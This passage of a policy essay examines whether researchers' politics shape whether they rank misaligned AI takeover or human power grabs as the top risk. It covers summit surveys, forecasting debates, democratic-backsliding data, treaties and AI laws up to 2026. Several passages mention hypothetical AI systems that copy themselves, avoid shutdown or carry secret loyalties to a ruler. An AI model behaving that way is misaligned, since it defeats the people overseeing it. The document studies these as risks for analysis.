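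Some attendees gave openly political reasons for their choices. One thought the field should spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because they expected national security agencies to deal with it in the near term. But the same person wanted the field to work more on the risk of an authoritarian state, and saw those agencies as a likely source of one. Another favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might understand it more easily. A view of the state clearly affects which danger comes first, especially in the first attendee's comments. But the organisers picked these comments out as notable, so we can't tell from them how many attendees reasoned this way.

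The group's priorities also differed by when they expected AGI. People who gave even odds of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. This fits the explanation that technical beliefs drive priorities, at least for misaligned takeover. The organisers did not publish a similar comparison between people who trust governments and people who don't, so readers cannot tell which belief matters more.

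One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a particular outlook, and then put memos about human takeover on the reading list. He guessed that the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another critic listed groups he considered important, including MIRI, the movement to pause AI, and academic machine learning. An attendee thought about half of them were decently represented.

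The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people who worry about it. But they replied that they had soon begun ordering the memos by attendees' votes, and that the memos about human takeover had been very popular. They also thought many people had probably answered before reading any memos. If so, the memos could not have changed those people's answers, though the invitations could still have determined who was there to answer.

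This matters much more for the result on misaligned takeover than for the one on human takeover. If the critic's 30% is right and the field is treated as one large group, the missing 70% would need an average score below −0.33 for the whole field to want less work on human takeover (0.3 × 0.78 ≈ 0.23, and 0.23 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.33). They would have to disagree quite strongly with the people at the summit. But an average of just +0.06 among the missing 70% would cancel out the result on misaligned takeover. Even at the summit, that result would have disappeared if eight of the 59 respondents had each answered one step higher.

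### Priorities and neglect

The summit question was about where to put additional resources. A danger can deserve more resources because few people are working on it, so the scores do not show that field leaders have stopped fearing misaligned AI.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, thinks this is part of the explanation. He guesses that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put between 10 and 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. If that ratio applied to the roughly 1,100 full-time workers the field had in 2025, 11 to 110 people would be working on power concentration. The ratio is one person's guess and combines money with labour, but the gap would still be large if his estimate were several times too high.

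A simple model shows why neglect makes such a difference. If each doubling of effort on a problem does the same amount of good, the good done by one more worker is proportional to *I* ÷ *R*, where *I* is the importance of the problem and *R* is the effort already going into it. By this model, a researcher who considers misaligned takeover five times as important as power concentration would still do more good working on power concentration if takeover already received more than five times as much effort.

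| Effort on misaligned takeover compared with power concentration | Value of one more worker on misaligned takeover | Value of one more worker on power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 times as much | 0.05 | 1 |

At either end of MacAskill's range, this researcher should advise the organisers to put more into work on human takeover, even though the researcher fears misaligned AI much more. That advice might have nothing to do with the researcher's politics.

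MacAskill also polled people at the summit, asking them to rank nine areas by where they would assign a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. AI's effect on how people reason and make decisions tied for third with how to govern the world after AGI, and biological risks came fifth. Only 16 people took part, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond may not have been typical. They also came from the same meeting as the larger survey's respondents, so the poll adds little independent evidence.

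Something probably changed between the 2020 and 2026 surveys, but they cannot show how much of the apparent shift from fearing machines to fearing people was a change of mind. Respondents in 2020 judged which disaster was most likely, while a different group in 2026 said where more effort should go. The 2026 attendees could also choose threat models, such as AI-enabled coups, that had hardly existed in 2020.

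Researchers can be wrong about their own community's priorities too. AE Studio asked effective altruists to rate different causes and to predict how others would rate them. Respondents expected the community to rate AI risk and other existential risks highest, but it rated global health and animal welfare higher. Funding was closer to the predictions than to the ratings, which may reflect the priorities of large donors such as Open Philanthropy. Inferring a community's beliefs from its spending or its best-known members could lead to the same mistake.

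### Experts with other starting points

People who study AI policy in Europe also worry about concentrated power, but usually that of companies. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned European officials, academics and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and industry. In the first round, in April and May 2024, 22 people each chose up to three AI risks they considered most prominent for democratic societies.

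| Risk | Number who chose it |
|---|---|
| Concentration of power in AI companies | 12 |
| Disinformation and electoral microtargeting | 10 |
| Bias and discrimination | 9 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 5 |
| Safety and security of advanced AI | 5 |

The 55% (12 out of 22) is not directly comparable with the 73% at the summit who wanted more work on human takeover, because the two groups answered different questions and had different culprits in mind. The European list had no option for a government that uses AI to entrench itself, and surveillance was the closest to it. The question also asked about democratic societies, which steered people towards political harms and away from extinction. Only 22 of the 203 people invited took part in that round.

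The panel shows that people can doubt the state's abilities and still want it to do more. Most of the experts (81%) thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Yet in the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should go on relying on industry to regulate itself. Among ways to keep EU rules effective, the experts gave their highest score to properly funding the authorities that enforce them. Someone in AI safety who also expected governments to fall behind might instead conclude that engineers should solve the problem themselves.

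*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* covers a more technical group, mainly academics who publish on machine learning. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. About 9% of those who gave their occupation were safety researchers, so the averages for that group come from at most about ten people.

Field asked people to rate nine statements. None was openly about politics, but one, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", contained a political assumption. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. Someone might disagree because they think a clever AI would resist, or because they think its owner would refuse to switch off something so profitable and no government would force them to. The ratings don't show which of these reasons people had.

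When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, some people brought up politics unprompted. One thought the most pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another pointed to slow damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality, rather than a rogue AI. Surveys with questions only about the AI itself will tend to miss people who hold these views or record them as unconcerned.

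### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics such as Bareis and colleagues say that talk of uncontrollable AI diverts attention from harms that are already happening. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

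People were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, and reading about catastrophe did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they last read about. It is weaker evidence about governments and research funders. A reader can worry about both discrimination and extinction, but a legislature can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation cannot give the same money to two projects. Reading headlines in an experiment is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

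Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, doubt messages about extinction for a different reason. They argue that these messages have not produced lasting public action, and suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect the danger to their own lives. They also argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise public concern more, and they tested messages to check this.

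The two findings are compatible, since a message can leave people's other worries intact and still fail to get anyone to a protest. Together they count against a threat model in which the public forces governments to act once it hears that AI could kill everyone. People might believe the warning but still worry more about their jobs. Politicians seeking their votes would then have good reason to promise help with unemployment and put off dealing with superintelligence.

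### Two months of argument

If researchers disagreed mainly because they had not heard each other's arguments, a long and careful discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such a discussion, held in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts.

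For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

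They also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change people's minds. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If the event would lower their estimate to 6.2%, then its absence should raise the estimate to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

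Four beliefs explained much of the disagreement between the two sides. The groups differed on how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger, which is a political question.

The Forecasting Research Institute did not measure how much each belief contributed to the gap, but some participants' explanations suggest that the political belief mattered. Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates of the danger during the project, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. This is what we would expect if their threat models included political assumptions, though three people are too few to support a general rule.

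The two groups also differed on questions more general than politics or AI. The sceptics believed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. A person's general sense of how fast the world changes could easily influence both their technical forecasts and their politics, which would make it look as if one had caused the other.

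The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But they differed greatly on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Someone who expects four more centuries of human control can reasonably expect institutions to learn a lot in that time.

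The definition of catastrophe excluded some political disasters, such as a permanent world dictatorship with a large population and a healthy economy. An event counted only if it caused extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The debate therefore shows that views about society can affect how much someone fears AI, but it doesn't show whether those views lead people to fear dictators more than AI.

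The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). Field's survey also suggests that arguments do little to change people's views. He randomly assigned participants one of four short texts, including an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Their views barely changed, whichever text they got. But only 87 people got that far in the survey, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

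### How to test the link

None of these surveys or experiments shows that a researcher's politics affects which AI threat they put first. Some asked researchers about their politics but did not publish a comparison with how those researchers ranked threats. Others asked about threats but published nothing about politics.

AE Studio came closest to linking researchers' politics to their priorities. It used a machine-learning method called a random forest to predict researchers' opinions from their personality and values. The liberty score was the most useful predictor of opinions on pausing or slowing AI, which suggests a link between a political value and a major question of strategy. But the result does not by itself show whether people who value liberty are for or against a pause, because the method measures only how useful a predictor is. The analysis was also exploratory, and with so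 many traits and questions, some will look strongly related by chance. Support for a pause also doesn't show how someone ranks threats, since they could want one out of fear of misaligned AI, coups or job losses.

The company published the anonymous data, so anyone could take the next step. A researcher could fit an equation such as:

support for a pause = *a* + *b* × liberty + *c* × progressive politics + *d* × expects AGI within five years + *e* × thinks alignment is on track

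The first step would be to estimate *b* and *c* without the last two terms. If both stayed large after the technical beliefs were added back, politics would predict something that those beliefs do not. The same data on effective altruists could show whether politics predicts how highly they rate AI risk compared with global health or animal welfare.

Only 125 alignment researchers took part, though, a sample that can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.25 or more. Four of them were conservatives, too few to show much about how conservatives think.

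Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) provides a larger dataset, but most of the people in it do not work on AI safety. It comes from a survey of readers of Scott Alexander's blog. Of the 5,975 who took part, about 5,500 agreed to make their answers public, which is enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.04. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, which compares these readers with the American public, shows that the survey asked about existential risk from AI. In earlier rounds, readers also described their politics, and in one round nearly 70% placed themselves on the left. An analyst could therefore look for a link between politics and fear of AI, but a general question about existential risk would not separate fear of a rogue AI from fear of a dictator who uses one.

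A proper test would need a new survey that asks researchers to rank misaligned takeover, AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment and misuse, estimate the odds of AI systems going wrong, and say how much they trust governments and companies to respond. Surveying the same people again a year later would help separate cause from effect. If trust in the first survey predicted how rankings changed by the second, politics would probably be shaping priorities. Researchers would seem to be adjusting their politics to fit the threats they worry about if their first rankings predicted later changes in trust.

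An experiment could have half of the researchers read about a government that contained a dangerous technology and the other half read about one that failed to, then ask them all to rank the threats. If the two groups ranked the threats differently but gave the same odds of AI systems going wrong, the political information would be the most likely reason for the difference. With 125 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, about half a standard deviation, so it would need to recruit a good share of the field.

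## What political science finds about how institutions fail, recover and cooperate

People can check their trust or distrust of governments against the historical record. Political scientists have counted how often democracies decline, how many survive and how many recover, though these counts depend heavily on how researchers define and measure a decline. They have also studied how villages and states cooperate when nobody can force them to.

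### Measuring a decline

Much of the evidence comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its staff record facts, such as the share of adults who may vote. They also ask thousands of country experts about things that can't be looked up, such as how far journalists censor themselves. Usually five to ten experts answer each question for a country, mostly on a scale from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. A statistical model adjusts for experts who score more harshly than others and gives less weight to those who often disagree with the rest.

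V-Dem combines the results into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers voting rights, elected officials, clean elections and the freedoms of association and expression. The Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties, the rule of law, and courts and legislatures that can check the executive. A leader who weakens the courts but leaves elections and the press alone therefore mainly lowers the liberal index.

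Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, suspected that experts' democracy scores had fallen partly because years of alarming news had led experts to score the same behaviour lower. They therefore gathered measures that need little judgement. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit made a serious attempt to stay in office in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. More journalists were jailed, but fewer were murdered. Little and Meng accept that democracy has declined in Hungary and Venezuela, but argue that if it were declining worldwide, incumbents should be winning more often.

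V-Dem's researchers replied that such measures miss what modern leaders do. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) point out that Correa removed term limits in Ecuador to seek a third term, while Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as he centralised power. A count of countries with term limits would record Turkey's change as progress.

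They also looked for signs of pessimism among the experts. General pessimism should lower scores almost everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined, while 11 improved and more than 100 showed no clear change. Experts who had become more pessimistic should also have lowered their old scores. Fewer than 1.4% changed any of the scores behind the electoral index in 2019 or later, and those who did showed no tendency towards pessimism. A separate study, *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, found that people who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about American democracy than other experts.

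These tests are reassuring but indirect. Knutsen and colleagues concede that their model probably could not correct the scores if all the experts on a country became stricter in the same years, and comparing experts with one another cannot reveal a mood they all share. The critics' case is strongest against the worldwide average, which has fallen only a little, and weaker against a large fall in a single country. For AI, individual countries matter more than the average because the leading companies are in so few of them.

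### Few democracies decline, and few of those survive

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) separates how often democracies start to decline from how often declining democracies survive, two questions that earlier studies had often merged. It counts a decline as an episode if the electoral index drops by at least 0.01 in a year and by at least 0.10 in total. The episode ends when the index stops falling for about five years or clearly recovers. Democracy has broken down if, for example, the country holds an election as an "electoral autocracy", meaning that its elections are too unfair for it to count as a democracy.

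Between 1900 and 2019, democracies began an episode of democratic decline in only 2% of the years in which they could have. But of the 84 episodes that had finished, only 19 (23%) ended without democracy breaking down.

The 98% is an annual figure, so it is less comforting than it sounds. From 1993 to 2019, 59 episodes began in a combined 2,188 years of democratic government across all the countries, a risk of about 2.7% a year. If every democracy faced that risk independently each year, its chance of at least one episode in 30 years would be 1 − 0.973³⁰, or 56%. In January 2025 the V-Dem Institute reported that 54% of democracies had avoided backsliding since 1994, so the true share was a little lower, at 46%, partly because some countries declined more than once. The halt to superintelligence that Scher and colleagues want might last for decades, so their plan has to allow for a serious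 decline in at least one of the governments enforcing it.

Boese and colleagues also found that countries whose courts could constrain the executive were less likely to start declining and less likely to break down if they did. The same was true of countries with long experience of democracy. Wealthier countries were less likely to start declining, but wealth made no clear difference once a decline had begun. Having democratic neighbours helped only after a decline had begun.

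These are correlations, and a country may have strong courts because its politicians already accept limits. Even so, the result for courts supports AI plans that rely on judges, as most of the safeguards for compute governance do. The result for neighbours gives some support to Bengio's network of democracies. Legislatures look less dependable, because the V-Dem Institute cites research finding that they can do very little to halt a decline once it has started. That is a problem for anyone counting on Congress to restrain a president with powerful AI.

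### How definitions change the odds

In 2025, the V-Dem Institute counted 49 episodes since 1994 with a known outcome, and democracy had survived in only 8 of them (16%). Boese and colleagues had counted 11 survivals in 47 episodes (23%) over nearly the same period, so even closely related studies disagree.

Other definitions give much better odds. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman 2025) lists 24 democracies that have seriously declined since the 1970s and finds that half stayed above the threshold for democracy. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues 2024) examines how many declines turned into substantial recoveries that began within five years.

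| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boese and colleagues | 84 finished episodes in democracies, 1900–2019 | Democracy never broke down | 23% |
| V-Dem Institute | 49 finished episodes in democracies, 1994–2023 | Democracy never broke down | 16% |
| Kaufman | 24 declining democracies, some still declining | No breakdown so far | 50% |
| Nord and colleagues | 204 finished episodes in any kind of regime, 1900–2022 | A substantial recovery followed | 48% |

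Kaufman's figure is higher partly because he includes countries whose decline has not finished. V-Dem left out 15 episodes in countries that were still declining but still democratic. The success rate since 1994 is 8 in 49, and including these episodes would change it to anywhere from 12.5%, if none of the democracies survives, to 36% (23 in 64), if all do. The threshold for counting a decline also affects the rate, because a country where voters remove a leader after the index has fallen by only 0.08 is not counted, although it may be the clearest success. Ten such cases would raise Boese and colleagues' figure to 31%.

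Nord and colleagues report a success rate that rises to 70% for the last 30 years, but they also count dictatorships that became harsher and then relaxed. Of the 44 recoveries that started from a democracy, 39 came only after democracy had broken down. So most declining democracies break down, but many come back. By the V-Dem Institute's count, democracy returned after 54% of the breakdowns since 1994. Adding those 22 or so countries to the eight that never broke down suggests that about six in ten declining democracies either kept or regained democracy.

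Many countries that returned to democracy did not keep it for long. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) found that 82% of those that returned before 1994 maintained it for five years. Since then only Mali and Malawi have, and both stopped being democratic in the sixth year. One reason is that the old rulers' allies remain in office. After Poland's governing party lost power in 2023, judges it had placed on the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed the new government's attempts to undo the party's changes. *Democratic Resilience in the Twenty-First Century* (Croissant and Lott, 2024) found that the national characteristics expected to protect democracy helped countries avoid decline and breakdown, but did not help them recover afterwards.

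The relevant success rate for AI depends on the threat model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades, so a country that lost its democracy for five years and then regained it might still have time to govern AI well. For someone who fears a sudden seizure of power, those five years could be when a ruler gets superintelligence, so the relevant figure is the chance that democracy never breaks down. Time also matters in ordinary politics, where the V-Dem Institute found that successful countries usually stopped the decline within about four years, and that almost none recovered fully from a breakdown if the decline had lasted more than a decade.

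### From soldiers to elected leaders

Democracies used to end most often in coups. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). Coups became much rarer after the Cold War, although soldiers have since taken power in several African countries, including Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Bermeo found that openly illegal methods such as military coups and election-day fraud had become less common, while executive aggrandizement and subtler manipulation of elections had not. Milan Svolik has estimated that elected leaders were responsible for about four in five democratic breakdowns since 2000.

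This supports nonplus's emphasis on heads of government. The record of past coups offers little support for the idea of a few people seizing power by force in a rich, long-established democracy, so Davidson and colleagues have to base that idea on predictions about what AI will be able to do.

Bermeo also describes "promissory" coups, whose leaders say they are defending democracy and will soon hold elections. These made up 35% of successful coups before 1990 and 85% afterwards, but the better democracy they promised seldom followed. Soares makes a similar promise on behalf of the group that carries out a pivotal act. Alignment researchers differ from soldiers, and some of the plotters were presumably lying from the start, but the record is still a good reason to want more than a promise from such a group.

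Voters could stop an elected leader more easily than they could stop an army. In 2018, Graham and Svolik ran a candidate experiment with about 1,700 Americans to test whether voters would reject candidates who took undemocratic positions. These positions included closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party and ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party. Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost 11.7% of the vote on average, but only 3.5% in match-ups that resembled real elections, where the candidates' parties and policies differed in the usual ways. About 13% of respondents were willing to abandon their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position.

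People may behave differently in a real election, and a loss of 3.5% is enough to decide a close one. But it would make no difference in a safe seat, and a leader who has redrawn the districts has more safe seats. The experiment counts against Barnett's expectation that society will respond in time, at least when the danger is the government itself.

In Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023, voters removed governments that had been eroding democracy. But the V-Dem Institute notes that leaders who fall before democracy breaks down have typically made a serious mistake, such as mismanaging the economy or engaging in large-scale corruption. Voters may tolerate an attack on the courts but not a recession, which makes Hadshar's scenario, in which AI keeps making everyone richer while a few oligarchs make the important decisions, more plausible than it may first appear.

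### The United States and other rich democracies

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the United States had stopped being a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, about the same as in 1965. In 2025 alone, the country dropped from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. A fall of this size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Erdoğan in Turkey. V-Dem now classes the United States as an electoral democracy (*Losing Liberal Democracy*, Verfassungsblog, 2026).

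Congress accounts for much of the change. V-Dem's measure of how far the legislature constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while its measure for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. This is mildly encouraging, because strong courts are consistently associated with democratic survival. The election-quality scores still date from 2024, because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years and the report came out before the November 2026 midterms.

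Experts on the United States all follow the same news, so a shared change of mood could explain part of the fall. But some of the evidence can be counted. In 2025 President Trump signed 225 executive orders, many on major issues, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all minor. A president can sign many orders in a healthy democracy, but the numbers fit the experts' opinion that Congress has given up much of its role. Judgements about whether a democracy has survived can also go out of date quickly. In January 2025 the V-Dem Institute listed the United States, with Brazil and Poland, as a recent example of a democracy that had avoided breakdown.

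Aschenbrenner may still be right that it would be worse for private companies to control superintelligence than for the US government to do so, but how long the constitutional checks have lasted is no longer enough to show this.

Other scholars think rich democracies are sturdier than these figures suggest. Daniel Treisman, whose work Kaufman cites, observed in 2023 that liberal democracies had fallen from 24% to 19% of countries since 2010, but that the share of countries with some form of democracy was close to a record high. He also argued that democracies as rich and long-lived as those of the West have very rarely failed. This fits an older finding by Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, described in *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020), that democracies become resilient once average income passes about $6,000 a year. Average income in the United States is far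 above that level, even after adjusting for inflation.

Kaufman accepts the pattern but thinks it incomplete, because studies that count only outright collapses miss democracies that decline a long way and survive. An American who starts from the record of declining democracies would put the chance of avoiding breakdown at roughly one in five, but the estimate would be far higher if based on the record of rich, old democracies. Boese and colleagues found no sign that wealth helps once a decline is under way, which supports using the record of declining democracies, but too few very rich democracies have begun to decline for this finding to be conclusive.

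### Cooperation without a ruler

Olson expected large groups to need coercion or selective rewards to serve a common interest. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, found many groups that managed without an outside ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that people shared, in some cases for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed each citizen to send only as many cows to the common mountain pasture as he could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more and kept half the money.

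The successful groups agreed on who could use the resource, and the users helped write the rules. Monitors were users or answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeat offences. Disputes were easy to settle, and the national government left the group alone. Groups that lacked most of these features, such as some fishing communities on the Turkish coast, often failed. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found that Ostrom's principles held up fairly well.

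Ostrom also ran laboratory experiments with James Walker and Roy Gardner, published as *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Participants shared a resource that lost value if they overused it. When they could neither talk nor fine one another, they earned about 21% of the possible return. When they could talk regularly, they earned 73%, although nothing bound them to their promises. When they could fine one another but not talk, they earned only 9% after the cost of the fines. Groups that could talk and then chose their own system of fines earned 90%.

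These results contradict the most pessimistic view of AI companies, that they must race because nobody can compel them to stop. The leading companies can talk to one another, though competition law limits what they may agree to. The experiments also give reason for caution about imposing controls on the world without agreement, as Bostrom's dominant superpower would.

But the comparison with a pasture fails in two ways. Villagers who overgraze a pasture harm themselves, while much of the risk from AI falls on people outside the companies, so an agreement that suited the companies might not protect anyone else. Small penalties for a first offence also make sense when villagers overgraze, because the pasture will recover. If one unsafe training run could kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes, the group would have to prevent even the first offence.

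### When treaties hold

Like Ostrom's villagers, states have no ruler above them, but their record of cooperation is worse. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies. Treaties on trade and finance generally worked, while those on the environment, human rights and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve a treaty's results.

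The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer has been unusually successful for an environmental treaty. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made joining attractive, and it later added a fund to help poorer countries comply. Every country joined, and production of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%. In 2018 air samples showed scientists that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable penalties. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target.

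The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would keep chips from countries that refused to join, a kind of trade restriction that worked in the Montreal Protocol. Advanced chips also come from only a few manufacturers, as ozone-depleting chemicals did. But the chemical manufacturers could sell substitutes at a modest cost. Nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that offers the same military and economic advantages, so countries would be much more tempted to cheat. Cheating would also be harder to detect, because nothing equivalent to the air samples used to monitor ozone-depleting chemicals would reveal a hidden training run.

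Arms control shows that rivals can verify an agreement about weapons they care about. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and stationed inspectors outside each other's factories. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and that treaty expired in February 2026. Good inspections did not keep these agreements in force once relations between the two countries had collapsed.

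Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states seldom agree to limit arms. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own country attack or compete. A deal is possible only if they can check compliance without learning too much else. Counting missiles often meets that condition, but inspecting a data centre might not, because the same chips could be running secret military software or a company's most valuable model. Hardware that proves a rule was followed without exposing the computation is therefore more important than its place in most AI treaty plans suggests. Until such hardware works, a state could sincerely want to halt AI development and still refuse inspections.

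The treaty evidence weakens both extremes in the AI debate. States have sometimes given up things they valued, which weakens Yudkowsky's old view that no ordinary human means could restrain AI developers. But states have also often failed to act on fears they shared, so there is reason to doubt that fear of extinction will be enough.

### Where AI could change the odds

The record comes entirely from a world in which rulers needed the cooperation of many people. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow to use force, legislators climbed the fences to get in, and within hours they had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office. The statistics would predict this outcome in a rich democracy with strong courts, but it depended partly on soldiers who hesitated.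 We could infer little from the same statistics about a country whose president could send machines that wouldn't hesitate.

Wealth might also stop protecting democracy. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, as summarised by Kaufman, think development helps democracy because it spreads money and power among businesses, workers and cities that a leader cannot easily control. They make an exception for rich oil states, where a few people hold both. If AI made a country richer but concentrated its income in a few companies, that country might be another exception, though the dispute over how oil affects democracy is a reason for caution.

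A simple model shows why speed matters. Let *r* be the yearly chance that opponents stop a leader who is dismantling democracy, and *b* the yearly chance that democracy breaks down. If both stay constant, the chance that democracy survives is *r* ÷ (*r* + *b*). Setting *r* at 5% and *b* at 16% gives a survival rate of 24% and an average episode of just under five years, close to what Boese and colleagues found. If AI let leaders work twice as fast, *b* would be 32% and the survival rate would fall to 14%. If it also let their opponents work twice as fast, the rate would stay at 24%.

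A leader who controls the executive branch can use new AI tools immediately. Opponents may find it harder to speed up. AI can help them find corruption, draft lawsuits and organise, but they still have to wait for the next scheduled election, and courts are slow partly because they hear both sides.

AI systems with the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues describe could also make recovery harder. Poland's new government can at least wait for the judges its predecessor appointed to finish their terms, but such an AI system would have no fixed term and might help train its own replacement.

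## What governments, companies and voters did from 2023 to 2026

Many threat models depend on political assumptions that events since 2023 have partly tested. Some depend on governments acting too late, some on a government using powerful AI responsibly, and some on rivals being unable to agree on restraint. By December 2026, several governments had passed mostly mild laws on the most capable AI. The US government had punished an AI company for refusing to allow two uses of its model, and the heads of rival companies had started to propose limits on their own products.

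### Late and fairly mild laws

California nearly enacted a strong AI safety law in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit, and the state could have sued them over disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

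Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to disclose what they are doing. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

| Law | Status | Main requirements | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No outside audits |
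| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No outside audits |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Audits start only in 2028 |
| AI Act (EU) | Commission can enforce the rules for these models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, or face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes |

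These laws disprove the claim that governments will do nothing, but they may not have come in time. According to figures Williams reported, the length of software tasks that AI can complete was doubling every three or four months. At that rate, it would have grown 13- to 32-fold in the 15 months between Newsom's veto and the day SB 53 took effect.

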